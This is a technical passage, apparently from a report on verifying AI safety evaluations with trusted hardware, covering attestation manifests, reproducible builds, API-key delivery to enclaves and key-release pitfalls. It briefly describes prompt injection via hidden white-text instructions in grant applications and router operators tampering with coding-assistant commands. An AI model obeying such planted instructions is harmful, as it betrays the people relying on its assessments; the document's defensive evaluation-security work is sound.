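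A file that stays on a disk outside the enclave needs more care, because the host could alter it between the hashing and the use. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, a system for attesting facts about language models, load a dataset into the enclave's memory if it fits. Otherwise the program hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together in a finite field:

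D = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Here dᵢ is a record and i is its position in the file. The product is the same whatever order the program reads the records in, and the position numbers make it detectable if the host swaps two of them. On a machine with Intel TDX and an H100, the in-memory method lengthened an MMLU run on Llama-3.1-8B from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes, and the record-by-record method lengthened one from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes. A set of 1,200 prompts fits easily in memory.

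Published designs differ in what they hash. For an evaluation, Chantasantitam and colleagues list the model, the tokenizer, the test set, the resulting metric and the GPU's report, but not the system prompt or the sampling settings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes the system prompt. An evaluator adopting a published design should probably first check it for such omissions.

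### The manifest for the invented example

If the evaluator and the provider choose the weights-inside arrangement and use a small open-weight model to grade the answers, their manifest could look like this.

| Entry | Content | How the parties fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation program, model-serving software, GPU driver | Expected launch measurement | In the measured image |
| Model weights, 16-bit | Hash of the file | Program hashes it on loading |
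| Tokenizer | Hash of the file | Program hashes it on loading |
| System prompt | Hash of the text with a random number | Program hashes it on loading |
| Questions | One hash of all 1,200 prompts, in order | Program hashes them on loading |
| Marking guide | Hash of the file | Program hashes it on loading |
| Grading model and its instructions | Hash of the files | Program hashes them on loading |
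| Temperature | 0 | In the manifest |
| Top-p | 1 | In the manifest |
| Random seed | 1337 | In the manifest |
| Longest answer | 256 tokens | In the manifest |
| Attempts per question | 1 | In the manifest |
| Answers the grader cannot classify | Count as unsafe | In the manifest |
| Output | Share of unsafe answers in each of 12 categories | In the manifest |

The random number protects the system prompt from guessing. Without it, anyone could hash likely prompts until one matched, since a system prompt may be a single standard sentence. The manifest gives one hash for the whole question file because a separate hash for each question would let the provider hash texts from its own logs or training data and learn which of them were in the test.

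Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, so it matters a great deal to a safety score. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next token, while at 1 it samples tokens according to its own probabilities, so a prompt it always refuses at 0 might occasionally get a harmful answer.

Say the parties hash each entry's content with SHA-256, a standard hash function, join the results in order, and hash them again to get the manifest's hash:

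M = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₁₄)

Temperature is the eighth entry. The SHA-256 hash of the character "0" begins 5feceb66, and the hash of "1" begins 6b86b273. If someone changes the temperature from 0 to 1, h₈ changes while the other thirteen hashes stay the same, and the final calculation gives a value unrelated to M. The verifier expects M, so it rejects the report. It then compares the fourteen separate hashes to find which entry changed.

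The parties also have to agree on exactly how to write each value, because "0" and "0.0" mean the same temperature but give different hashes. The manifest protects the setting only if the program uses it. If the model-serving software ignored the manifest and applied its own default temperature, the hash would still be correct even though the run used the wrong setting. Someone has to read the source code to rule this out.

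### From a hash to source code

People read source code, but the hardware measures the binary files built from it. Matching the two requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces identical files. Without one, as Trask and colleagues explain, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. A party without the time or skill to rebuild the software can rely on an auditor it trusts. All honest rebuilders get the same measurement, so a single published mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

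Few projects achieve this in practice. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE applications in *They don't care about this*. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a published reference to compare a build with, or both. Seven of the other 27 gave the right measurement when built from public information alone, and three more did so after the developers supplied missing details. Nobody outside the projects could reproduce the remaining 91% of applications. More than four-fifths of the sample ran on Intel SGX and few ran in confidential virtual machines, so the rate may not apply to the latter.

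Builds often failed to reproduce for mundane reasons. One Microsoft framework gave the right measurement only when the researchers built it in a directory with the same name as Microsoft's. Two other packages generated a new certificate during every build, which changed the measurement. An evaluation image containing an API key would be just as hard for outsiders to rebuild, which is a good reason to send in secrets only after attestation. The choice of tools also mattered. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for repeatable builds were reproducible, compared with about 5% of those with no identifiable build system.

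Reproducible builds do not help if the provider keeps its model-serving code secret, because the evaluator has nothing to rebuild. The parties could instead use a builder that both trust. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) puts the builder in an enclave. The builder hashes the source code, compiles it in a sandbox that stops the code from interfering with the builder, and gets a hardware-signed report linking the source hash to the finished program. In the paper's tests, this added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox.

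The parties still need to know that the builder is honest, so its own image should be reproducible. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a build system from their company, Confidential.ai, that has a reproducible image. A developer can also send it source code over an encrypted connection, so the host never sees the code.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate work from Schnabl and colleagues' *Attestable Audits*, applies the method to private software. The builder issues a certificate that source code with hash h_S, under build settings with hash h_C, produces a program with measurement m_B. The verifier receives these three values but not the program. This could work for the provider's serving code if a reviewer acceptable to both sides read the source and confirmed its hash. The evaluator would check that h_S matches the hash the reviewer confirmed and that m_B matches the enclave's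 measurement. Without an independent review of the source, the evaluator learns only that some secret code produced the program.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues' design covers both the test and the model that people use afterwards. It has four parties: an auditor, who writes the test; a regulator, the only one the auditor shares it with; a provider, who keeps its model's weights secret; and a user, who wants to know that the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested.

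Their threat model includes an attacker on the network who can read, alter and forge messages. It also includes a host that has physical access and full administrative control, and that might copy memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state or look for leaks through timing. They trust the hardware vendor and do not try to prevent a host from shutting the service down. They want the weights and the test to stay secret, and the record to identify the model, the test and each later answer. They also want anyone to be able to inspect how the enclave's image was built, and each user session to start with empty memory so that nothing leaks from one session to the next.

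The protocol has three steps. In each one, a new enclave starts and attests, and the parties send it their encrypted files.

1. **Prepare.** This optional step is for models too large for the audit enclave. The provider uploads the full model M, and the enclave compresses it to a smaller version, M_q. It hashes both, publishes an attestation that M_q came from M, and returns the compressed model to the provider in encrypted form.
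2. **Audit.** The provider uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the measurements. It publishes one aggregate result, R, with an attestation that includes the hashes of the model and the test, and then shuts down.
3. **Inference.** The provider loads the model into another enclave for public use. This enclave fetches the earlier attestations and refuses to run a model with the wrong hash. Each answer comes with its own attestation.

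The attestations from the first two steps go into a transparency log, a public registry designed so that nobody can delete or rewrite an entry unnoticed. Sampling settings have no separate place in the record, so the hash covers them only if the auditor writes them into the test code. According to the text, the audit attestation also covers the result, R, but the published pseudocode passes only the two input hashes to the hardware and publishes R separately. A working system would also have to pass the hardware a hash of R.

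The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). They compared the enclave with two ordinary CPU set-ups and with a GPU server running the uncompressed model.

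| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the four-core CPU without an enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which stayed reserved for the host. Nearly all the remaining difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

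These multiples are tolerable for a small test. If all 1,200 answers in the invented example ran to 256 tokens, generating them at the prototype's speed would take about 46 hours and cost about $18, against 25 minutes on the GPU. Memory is a more serious limit, since a large model would not fit. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a GPU with confidential mode would cut the overhead to as little as five times. That now looks too pessimistic, given Chantasantitam and colleagues' timings and the small slowdown that McCann-Sayles and Verma report for such GPUs.

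A manifest that records the random seed can identify a run precisely, but it does not guarantee that a second run will give the same score. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three processor set-ups, and their paper lists one fixed seed, yet MMLU accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. They attribute the spread to random sampling.

### Is the deployed model the audited one?

To check the public service, a user first looks up the audited model's hash and score in the log. Their software then checks the service's attestation and sends the encrypted prompt. The service returns the answer with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score. If the answer is harmful, the user can take this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

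The link is weakest when the auditor tests a compressed model (M_q) and the provider deploys the full one (M). The attestation from the preparation step proves that M_q was derived from M, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of M_q as a valid approximation for M. But the two models scored differently on MMLU, at 51.4% and 58.9%. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of one answer in 500, but a sample with only about a dozen toxic answers could easily miss a real change. A GPU enclave large enough for the full model would make the compression unnecessary.

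A matching hash of the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the system. The provider could deploy the audited weights with a different system prompt, a higher temperature or a search tool without changing the hash. To detect such changes, the public service would need its own manifest, and the user's software would have to compare it with the one from the audit.

The opposite problem arises when a provider updates the model. Changing a single weight gives a new hash, so the old audit no longer applies, even if the change was harmless. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest chaining attestations, so that one record shows how the provider fine-tuned an audited model and a later one shows that the resulting model gave a certain answer. The chain helps trace a model's history but, like the compression record, doesn't show how the new version behaves. This matters because fine-tuning can undo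 safety training.

All of this requires the provider to run its public service in enclaves. If it uses ordinary servers, the user has no attestation to check, and the model described in the audit certificate may not be the one they are using. In the key-inside arrangement, even the evaluator has no hash of the weights that it can trust.

### ManaTEE and the grant-evaluation design

TikTok started ManaTEE, an open-source framework, in 2024, and it now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. In *ManaTEE*, an undated post on TikTok's developer site, Sun and Choi describe how a provider uploads its model to an enclave and runs a test script that both sides have agreed on. The signed result includes a nonce and hashes of the model and the script. They demonstrate this with a widely used package of standard benchmarks.

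ManaTEE protects the provider more than the evaluator because both sides know the script. It therefore suits a company that wants to prove its score on a known test better than an evaluator with 1,200 secret prompts. It is unclear from the post whether the record covers the system prompt or sampling settings outside the script. The attestation could also confuse a verifier because it carries the model's hash in a field called "eat_nonce", which suggests a random number. The hash is the same in every run, so it cannot show that a report is new, and the verifier must also check for a fresh nonce.

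Bicakci's design for assessing grant applications, which nobody has yet built, keeps a more complete record. The funding agency signs a manifest with hashes of the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. The agency adds the manifest to a transparency log when it adopts its policy, so it cannot quietly change the rules after seeing the applications. For each application, the enclave signs a bundle with the time, the AI's assessment, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the output.

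The applicant writes the input and may hide instructions to the model in it, for example in white text. The agency removes hidden content before the assessment, and the two hashes of the application let an auditor check that it removed nothing else. A model evaluator writes its own questions and has less need of these hashes, but it could follow Bicakci's advice on who should keep the manifest. He would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to hold it, because an agency that both follows and maintains the manifest has a conflict of interest.

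### A bad test, faithfully recorded

Bicakci accepts the objection that attestation does not improve a bad test. If the grading model in the invented example mistook polite refusals for unsafe answers, the manifest would contain the correct hash of a bad grader, and the hardware would sign twelve wrong numbers. Outsiders might take the certificate as a sign that the test is good.

The objection is right about the score, but the record still helps people investigate a suspected flaw. The evaluator can give the questions, the marking guide and the grader to an independent reviewer, who hashes them and confirms that they are the ones used in the run. Without the manifest, the evaluator could hand over an improved version undetected. If the reviewer finds that the grader is faulty, its hash can be used to find every other score that depended on it. The record also makes comparisons between models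 more reliable. When two manifests differ only in the weights, a difference between the scores cannot come from a change in the test, although a bad test may still penalize one model more than the other.

A more troubling limit is that a manifest describes only one run, so it doesn't reveal other runs that someone chose to leave out. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one laboratory tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best. A provider could do the same with attested evaluations, and the certificate for the winning version would still be genuine. The parties could prevent this by having the program start only after the manifest is in a public log. Anyone could then count the entries and ask about runs whose results weren't published.

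## How an API key or decryption key reaches the enclave unseen

Once the attestation report covers the agreed program and its manifest, each party can decide whether to trust the enclave with a secret. The secret must then reach the enclave without anyone reading it on the way. In the key-inside arrangement, the provider's secret is an API key, which is a short string. In the weights-inside arrangement, the provider encrypts the weights once, keeps the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, and has to deliver only the decryption key. The evaluator can do the same with its prompts.

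Most programs that call a model read the API key from an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Whoever deploys the job types in the key and can read it. In an external evaluation, that is often the evaluator's staff, from whom the provider wants to keep the key. Running the same program in an enclave does not hide the key from them, because they still handle it before it enters the enclave.

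An environment variable is even less private on Confidential Space, Google's enclave service. Google Cloud's sample attestation token lists the program's environment variables with their values, and the token is signed but not encrypted. An API key set this way would go to the attestation service and to everyone who later received the token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone with a copy of the enclave's image can extract a key built into it. The key therefore has to arrive after the enclave has started, encrypted so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

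### The provider checks the report and encrypts the key

The simplest method has no intermediary. The provider checks the attestation report with its own software and encrypts the API key with the public key that the report covers. Suppose that in the invented example the provider has offered a key to its unreleased model instead of the weights. The run then goes like this:

1. The evaluator asks the host to start the agreed image, which contains no secrets.
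2. The program creates a key pair in protected memory and contacts the provider, which replies with a nonce.
3. The program obtains an attestation report covering the nonce, the manifest and the public key, and sends it to the provider with the public key.
4. The provider applies the acceptance rule. If the report passes, it creates an API key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key, signs the encrypted message and sends it.
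5. The program checks the signature and decrypts the API key, which stays in protected memory.
6. The evaluator attests the enclave with its own nonce and sends its encrypted prompts and marking guide.
7. The program sends each prompt to the provider's server over TLS, with the API key in the header of the request, and marks the answers inside the enclave.
8. The program releases the twelve scores and shuts down. The provider cancels the API key.

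| Step | What the evaluator sees | What the host sees | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | The image | The image | The image |
| 2–3. Attestation | The report, if it asks for a copy | Nonce, report and public key | Nonce, report and public key |
| 4–5. Key delivery | Nothing | A short encrypted message | The API key, which it created |
| 6. Prompt delivery | Its own prompts and marking guide | Encrypted data and its size | Nothing |
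| 7. Test | Nothing | Encrypted traffic, with its size and timing | Every prompt and every answer |
| 8. Result | Twelve scores | Encrypted data | Twelve scores |

The manifest must also list the address of the provider's server and the name of the model to request, instead of a hash of the weights or the tokenizer, because neither enters the enclave. The program must send the API key only to that server.

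Step 4 needs a signature as well as encryption because encryption hides the key but doesn't prove who sent it. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so the host could discard the provider's message and substitute an API key from its own account with the same provider. That account probably couldn't reach an unreleased model, but a test of a public model would run normally. If the provider keeps a history of prompts, the host could then read them in its account. The program can reject the substitute if the manifest names the provider's signing key.

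Google Cloud documents a variant for owners who keep their secrets outside its cloud. The owner opens a TLS connection to the enclave and asks for an attestation token. Both ends of a TLS connection can calculate a value that nobody else can, and the program in the enclave uses it as the token's nonce. If the owner calculates the same value, that rules out the relay attack, and the owner can send the secret over the connection. In Google's developer walkthrough, *Use Confidential Space with protected resources*, one fictional company writes this check for its data and accepts only the hash of a single audited image. Another company deploys the program and never sees the data. An evaluator and a provider could divide the work in the same way.

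Direct delivery requires the provider, or a program it runs, to respond each time an enclave starts. If the machine crashes during the test, the private key is lost, and the new enclave needs a new report and a new delivery. This is a minor inconvenience in a test lasting a few hours, and it lets the provider ask why the program is restarting. Direct delivery would be impractical for a service that starts hundreds of machines a day, which is the main reason cloud companies offer an automated alternative.

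### A key service releases the key under a written policy

With a key service, or key broker, the owner of a secret writes down in advance which attestation evidence is good enough. The service then gives the key to any enclave that meets the policy. Amazon's version is AWS Key Management Service (KMS). For a provider that wants to send encrypted weights to a Nitro enclave, the procedure that AWS documents works like this:

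1. The provider creates a master key, which stays in KMS, and asks for a data key. KMS returns two copies of the data key, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
2. The provider encrypts the weights with the readable copy. It uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted copy of the data key to cloud storage.
3. The provider writes a policy under which KMS will decrypt the data key only for an enclave with certain measurements.
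4. The enclave fetches both files. It sends the encrypted data key to KMS with a signed attestation document, which contains the enclave's public key.
5. KMS checks the signature, compares the measurements with the policy, decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.
6. The enclave decrypts the data key, and then the weights.

The provider could use the same steps for an API key. KMS normally returns the decrypted data in one field of its reply. According to AWS, when the request includes an attestation document, that field is empty and a separate field contains a version that only the enclave can read. This protects the key from the parent instance, the ordinary virtual machine that starts a Nitro enclave and carries all its traffic.

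AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements that a policy can require. Three cover the whole image, the Linux kernel and the application. Two identify the parent instance and its access role, and the last covers the image's signing certificate. An enclave in debug mode reports zeros for all six, so it cannot satisfy a policy that requires real values. If a policy requires any of these measurements, KMS also refuses requests without a valid attestation document, as AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains.

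None of these six values covers the evaluation manifest, which the program loads after launch. The policy would therefore release the key to the approved program even if someone had started it with different prompts. AWS also lets a policy refer to a custom register. The program could record the manifest's hash there before it requests the key, and the policy could require that hash.

Google's service checks the attestation in one step and releases the secret in another. *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* describes a model running on a machine operated by a company that the model's owner doesn't trust. The program presents its attestation token to a "workload identity pool", which checks the token against the model owner's conditions. If the token meets them, the pool returns an access token for an account that can reach the protected model. Unlike the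 reply from KMS, an access token generally works for whoever holds it until it expires, so the program has to protect it as carefully as the secret itself.

The terms available for these conditions appear in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*. A policy for the invented example should probably require all of the following:

- The hash of the program's image equals the agreed one.
- The surrounding system image is a production version, with debugging off, and has the label "STABLE". Google normally supports such a version for about six months.
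- The operator has not overridden any environment variable or start-up command.
- The processor is of the agreed type.
- If the weights are inside, the GPU's confidential mode is "ON". Another setting, "DEVTOOLS", behaves similarly but switches the protections off.

The condition on environment variables is needed because an operator could otherwise steal the API key without access to the enclave's memory. Many programs read the address of the model provider's server from an environment variable. An operator who could change that variable could make the approved program send the API key, and then every prompt, to their own server.

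Gonzalez and Kolga's December 2025 description of Google's token did not mention the GPU, which left doubt about whether the token covered it. Google's current list includes a GPU condition, which partly resolves that doubt, but Google allows only one GPU per machine, too few for the largest models.

Providers that don't want to depend on a cloud company's key service can run an open-source one. *Key Broker Service (KBS)* describes a broker from Confidential Containers, a project that runs containers (programs packaged with their files) inside TEEs. One component in the enclave handles attestation and another requests the secret. In the project's version of the passport model, one broker issues a token and a second accepts it and releases the secret. The documentation recommends this setup when different organisations handle the two jobs. A benchmark consortium could run the broker that checks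 attestation and issues tokens while each provider kept its keys in its own broker, but the providers would have to trust the consortium's checks.

Several containers may share one confidential virtual machine, but the launch measurement covers only the machine, not the containers it starts later. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, the company that employs Asad and colleagues, explains that two different containers on the same machine therefore produce the same attestation. If the broker checked only the launch measurement, either container could obtain the other's secrets. The company's system adds an identity for each workload, and a container that runs the right image with different start-up arguments receives the encrypted files but no key.

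Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the cloud company can technically reach the keys. A service on the model owner's machines removes that risk, but the owner has to build it securely and validate attestation documents correctly, which is difficult. With a service inside the enclave, the key never leaves, but many enclaves have no permanent storage for it. For a single evaluation, a small service on the provider's machines seems best. It amounts to direct delivery, with the provider's approval automated.

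Another option is to divide the roles among companies. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, examines a set-up in which Google hosts the enclave, Intel checks the attestation and Amazon stores the secret. It reports no major vulnerabilities and concludes that customers no longer need to trust Google implicitly. That conclusion seems slightly too generous because, according to the review's own threat analysis, Intel's service fetches its reference values from a store at Google. The review acknowledges that someone who tampered with that store could get altered firmware accepted.

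### An attested relay adds the key

With direct delivery or a key service, the API key ends up in the memory of the evaluation program. That program may be large and depend on many outside libraries, and it processes text written by the model under test. A bug in the program or its libraries could expose the key. The alternative is to give the key to a separate, much smaller program that adds it to each outgoing request.

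In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a relay of this kind, called AEGIS, for a different purpose. The paper is about API routers, services that let customers reach several model providers through one address and one account. A router decrypts every request and answer, so its operator can copy passwords from the traffic, alter a command that a coding assistant is about to run, or replace a software package with a malicious one of a similar name. The operator can also restrict these changes to commands and packages to times when an auditor is unlikely to notice.

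AEGIS moves the part of the router that handles readable text, the relay, into an enclave. A small program on the customer's computer sends nothing until it has verified the relay's attestation. It then sends the request with a gateway credential, a password valid only at this router. The relay shows the host this credential but not the text. The host identifies the customer, chooses a provider account, and gives the relay that account's API key and the name of a destination. The relay looks up the name in a list inside its measured image, so the host cannot direct the request to a server of its own. The relay then replaces the gateway credential with the API key and forwards the text unchanged. The answer comes back the same way, and the host learns only the token count, the outcome and the delay.

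The customer's program never has the provider's API key, as an evaluation requires, but the host does. This makes sense for a commercial router, whose operator pays for the accounts. In an evaluation, the key belongs to the model provider and the host should not see it, so the provider would have to verify the relay through attestation and send the key to it directly. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting provider keys under a key held by the enclave as a possible extension, but have not built it.

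With that change, the evaluation program would hold only a gateway credential, which is useless to a thief who cannot reach the relay. The provider could protect its key by auditing the relay alone. The evaluator might then keep its evaluation code secret from the provider, which is difficult with direct delivery because the provider has to know that the code won't leak the key. The provider would still want to limit what the code can request, for example by having the relay allow only one model and count the requests. AEGIS deliberately leaves requests alone, so these checks would add code to audit.

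Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS on AWS Nitro Enclaves. All four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. However, they chose the attacks and built the defence themselves, and they excluded physical attacks and side channels, which extract secrets from effects such as timing. The relay's core has 851 lines of code. All 100 requests to each of three real providers succeeded. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, with 2.0 from the enclave and the rest from ordinary relaying. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. At the small-request median, the relay would add about seven seconds in total to the 1,200 prompts in the invented example.

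To find out how easily someone could audit the code, they planted ten faults in it and asked two AI coding tools to look for them. Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. One that Codex missed concerned the host's control over the model named in a request. In an evaluation, a fault like that could produce a score for the wrong model, so a clean report from one such tool gives little reassurance.

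AEGIS doesn't hide the size or timing of messages. When a model streams its answer token by token, the sizes of the encrypted pieces reveal each token's length, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such lengths. Xie and colleagues note that a router's operator is unusually well placed to do this, because it carries all the traffic and can collect examples to train on. They leave padding to future work. An evaluation program has no reader waiting for the first word, so it can avoid most of this leak by requesting each answer in one piece.

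### How a release goes wrong

AWS and Google let a key-release policy accept any image with a particular signature, so the policy doesn't have to change after every update, as it would if it contained the hash of one exact image. For the greatest flexibility, AWS recommends combining the signing certificate with the parent instance's role. This flexibility is dangerous in an evaluation because an evaluator who holds the signing key can sign a new program that prints the API key, and the service will release the API key to that program.

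Even an honest signer poses a risk, because its old images keep their valid signatures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts a retired enclave with a known flaw, obtains the decryption key under a policy that nobody has updated, and uses the flaw to extract the key. The parties can prevent both problems by requiring the exact hash of the agreed image and deleting that hash from the policy after the test.

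A policy can also specify the right program but not the system it must run on. Pey and colleagues found that a secret's owner could easily omit the condition that excludes Confidential Space's debug image, which allows remote login. The machine's operator could then run the approved program on the debug image, copy its attestation token and use the token elsewhere to obtain the secret. They listed no existing control against this mistake and recommended clearer instructions.

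Anyone who can edit a key service's policy can get the key, because the service releases it to whoever the policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds themselves to the policy and decrypts the weights without accessing the enclave.

A KMS key can be usable outside the enclave without anyone editing its policy. If the owner creates the key without writing a policy, AWS supplies a default that gives the owning account full access, including decryption. A strict rule for the enclave does not cancel a broader permission elsewhere, and a rule that permits decryption without an attestation condition could let even a compromised parent instance use the key. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for unsafe settings, therefore checks every rule that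 permits decryption and reports any that lacks an attestation condition.

In an evaluation, it matters whose administrator can edit a key's policy. The provider's staff can already see the provider's API key, so they gain nothing by editing its policy. But if the evaluator kept its decryption key in a service the provider runs, they could edit that key's policy and read the 1,200 prompts. Each party should therefore keep its key in a service the other does not control. For example, an evaluator testing a Google model would do better to keep the key to its prompts outside Google's key service.

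**A gateway can expose the API key on its way out.** Direct delivery and KMS both encrypt the secret with the attested public key, so no proxy or load balancer on the way in can read it. But the enclave also sends the API key out in the header of every request to the provider. If those requests pass through a company gateway that decrypts and inspects traffic, the gateway's operator can read both the API key and the prompts.

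The enclave must therefore open its own TLS connection to the provider and check the server's certificate. AEGIS accepts any certificate for the right name from a recognised certificate authority, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised authority could issue a false one. The relay could accept only the provider's specific key, but then it would stop working whenever the provider changed that key, until someone rebuilt the image and published a new measurement.

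**The program writes the key to a log.** Programs often log the full text of failed requests for debugging, and the request header contains the API key. If the log leaves the enclave, so does the key. Attestation does not detect this, because the logging is part of the approved program. The parties can check for it before the real test by running the program with a dummy key, deliberately causing errors, and searching all output for the key. The relay reduces the risk because the evaluation program never receives the API key and so cannot log it.

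### Limiting what a stolen key is worth

The provider can assume that one of these failures will eventually happen and issue a key that limits the harm. In the invented example, the key only needs permission to send prompts to one model and receive text back. It doesn't need permission to list past requests, upload files, train models or create more keys. If the provider's normal keys allow all of this, a restricted key is worth creating.

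A usage cap limits how much a thief can do with a stolen key. The test makes 1,200 requests, each with an answer of at most 256 tokens, for a maximum of 307,200 output tokens. The provider could disable the key after 1,300 requests, which leaves some room for retries. It can also compare its count with the number it expects. If the server has answered 1,290 requests and the program needed only 1,205, somebody else has probably been using the key. The cap protects less when the key opens a model without safety training, because a thief might need only a few answers.

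The provider can create the API key just before delivery, set it to expire after, say, six hours, and revoke it as soon as the scores arrive. It can revoke the key at any time without the evaluator's or host's cooperation, because its own servers check the key. The provider could also have the enclave sign each request with its attested private key, so that a copied API key would be useless on another machine, but this would require changes to the provider's servers.

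None of this works for a key that decrypts weights. Once someone has both the key and the encrypted file, the provider can't revoke their access, and changing the policy only prevents the key from being released again. The provider therefore has to limit the damage beforehand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend not reusing one key for many copies of a model, recording every use of the key service, and, for particularly risky models, keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs the weights. They also advise guarding the encrypted file, because a thief could store it for years in case the key leaks or the encryption is broken. Much of the appeal of the key-inside arrangement is probably that the provider can recover from a mistake by cancelling one API key.

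### What the provider sees, and which model answers

Delivering the API key to the enclave secretly does not protect the prompts from the provider, whose servers still receive each one in readable form. The evaluator still depends on the provider's promises about retention. The relay doesn't change this, and Xie and colleagues assume throughout that the provider is honest.

There is also nothing in the enclave that shows which model produced an answer. The reply usually includes a model name, but the server can write any name there. A provider could sign its answers, which would prove their origin and make them harder to deny later, but the signature wouldn't identify the weights.

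The precautions against theft make this problem slightly worse, because a key that works only for one evaluation lets the provider identify every request in that evaluation. The provider could send those requests to a more cautious version of the model, or add a system prompt that customers will never have. An evaluator could avoid being identified this way by opening an ordinary customer account, but only if the model is already available to customers.

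After the release, the evaluator could repeat some of its prompts through a customer account and compare the answers. Large differences would justify asking the provider for an explanation, but they would not prove deception, since providers often change a model between testing and release. Small differences can come from random sampling or different hardware.

### An attested endpoint at the provider

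The provider can close both gaps by running the model in an enclave of its own. The evaluation program then attests that enclave against reference values in the manifest and encrypts each prompt with the public key in the attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this exchange for any customer with private data. They contrast it with a setup where a service decrypts requests before passing them to the enclave, so that the enclave can still protect the weights but not the prompts.

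In the reference design, the enclave's software is a general loader that can run many different models, and its launch measurement is the same for all of them. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from that measurement alone which model is answering, so the attestation report also has to cover the hash of the weights, and any system prompt and sampling settings on the provider's side.

The evaluator, or a reviewer it trusts, needs to read the loader's source code and confirm that it doesn't store or copy prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think this is feasible because the loader doesn't need to contain any secrets, and they suggest publishing the source or sharing it among the parties. A provider whose serving software is a trade secret would have to separate that software from the loader, or use the kind of attested build described earlier.

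Xie and colleagues propose that a relay make the same check and forward requests only to an enclave with an approved measurement. The relay would then pass on encrypted text it could not read, so nobody would have to trust it with the prompts. Their prototype does not do this because it connects to ordinary provider servers.

Even with an attested endpoint, the provider sees how many prompts arrive, when, and roughly how long they are. It also knows from the API key that a test is under way. But if it substituted another model, the hash in the attestation report would change, and the evaluation program would not send its prompts.

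## What the evaluation program may do and what may leave

Once both parties have released their secrets, the program in the enclave can read the prompts, the marking guide and either the weights or the API key. The hardware keeps the host from reading this data, but it doesn't stop the program from sending it out. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running models in confidential containers, lists risks that the hardware doesn't prevent, including a malicious program from the model provider, a vulnerability in the code that runs the model, and an application that logs its users' text. The evaluator and the provider therefore need their own controls on egress, which is any data that leaves the enclave, including results, logs and network requests.

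### Both sides approve the code

In the design by Trask and colleagues, the enclave runs code only after both the evaluator and the provider approve it. A reviewer has to trace the secrets through the program, from the line that reads them to every place where data could leave. The provider's reviewer might ask whether the grading code can reach the weights, and the evaluator's might ask whether the model-serving code keeps copies of the prompts. An approval should apply to one exact set of files, including outside libraries, so even a small correction needs a new approval.

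Reviewers can test the program without the real secrets. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes an evaluation of private training data in which the evaluator wrote and tested its code on mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents. The evaluator then submitted the code to the developer for review. If only the developer has something to protect, one mock dataset and a veto for the developer are enough. In a double-blind evaluation, each side may need a mock version of the other's material.

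Approval is weak protection if nothing else restricts the code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, describes this problem in PySyft, the OpenMined software that handles approvals in Trask and colleagues' design. Versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, and they ran approved code inside the server's own process without proper isolation. Anyone who got one harmful function past a reviewer could take over the server. The 2026 Gemini pilot used a later version, 0.10. Whatever software the parties choose should run approved code in a sandbox that blocks files and commands the test does not need, to limit what a reviewer's mistake can expose.

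### Closing the network

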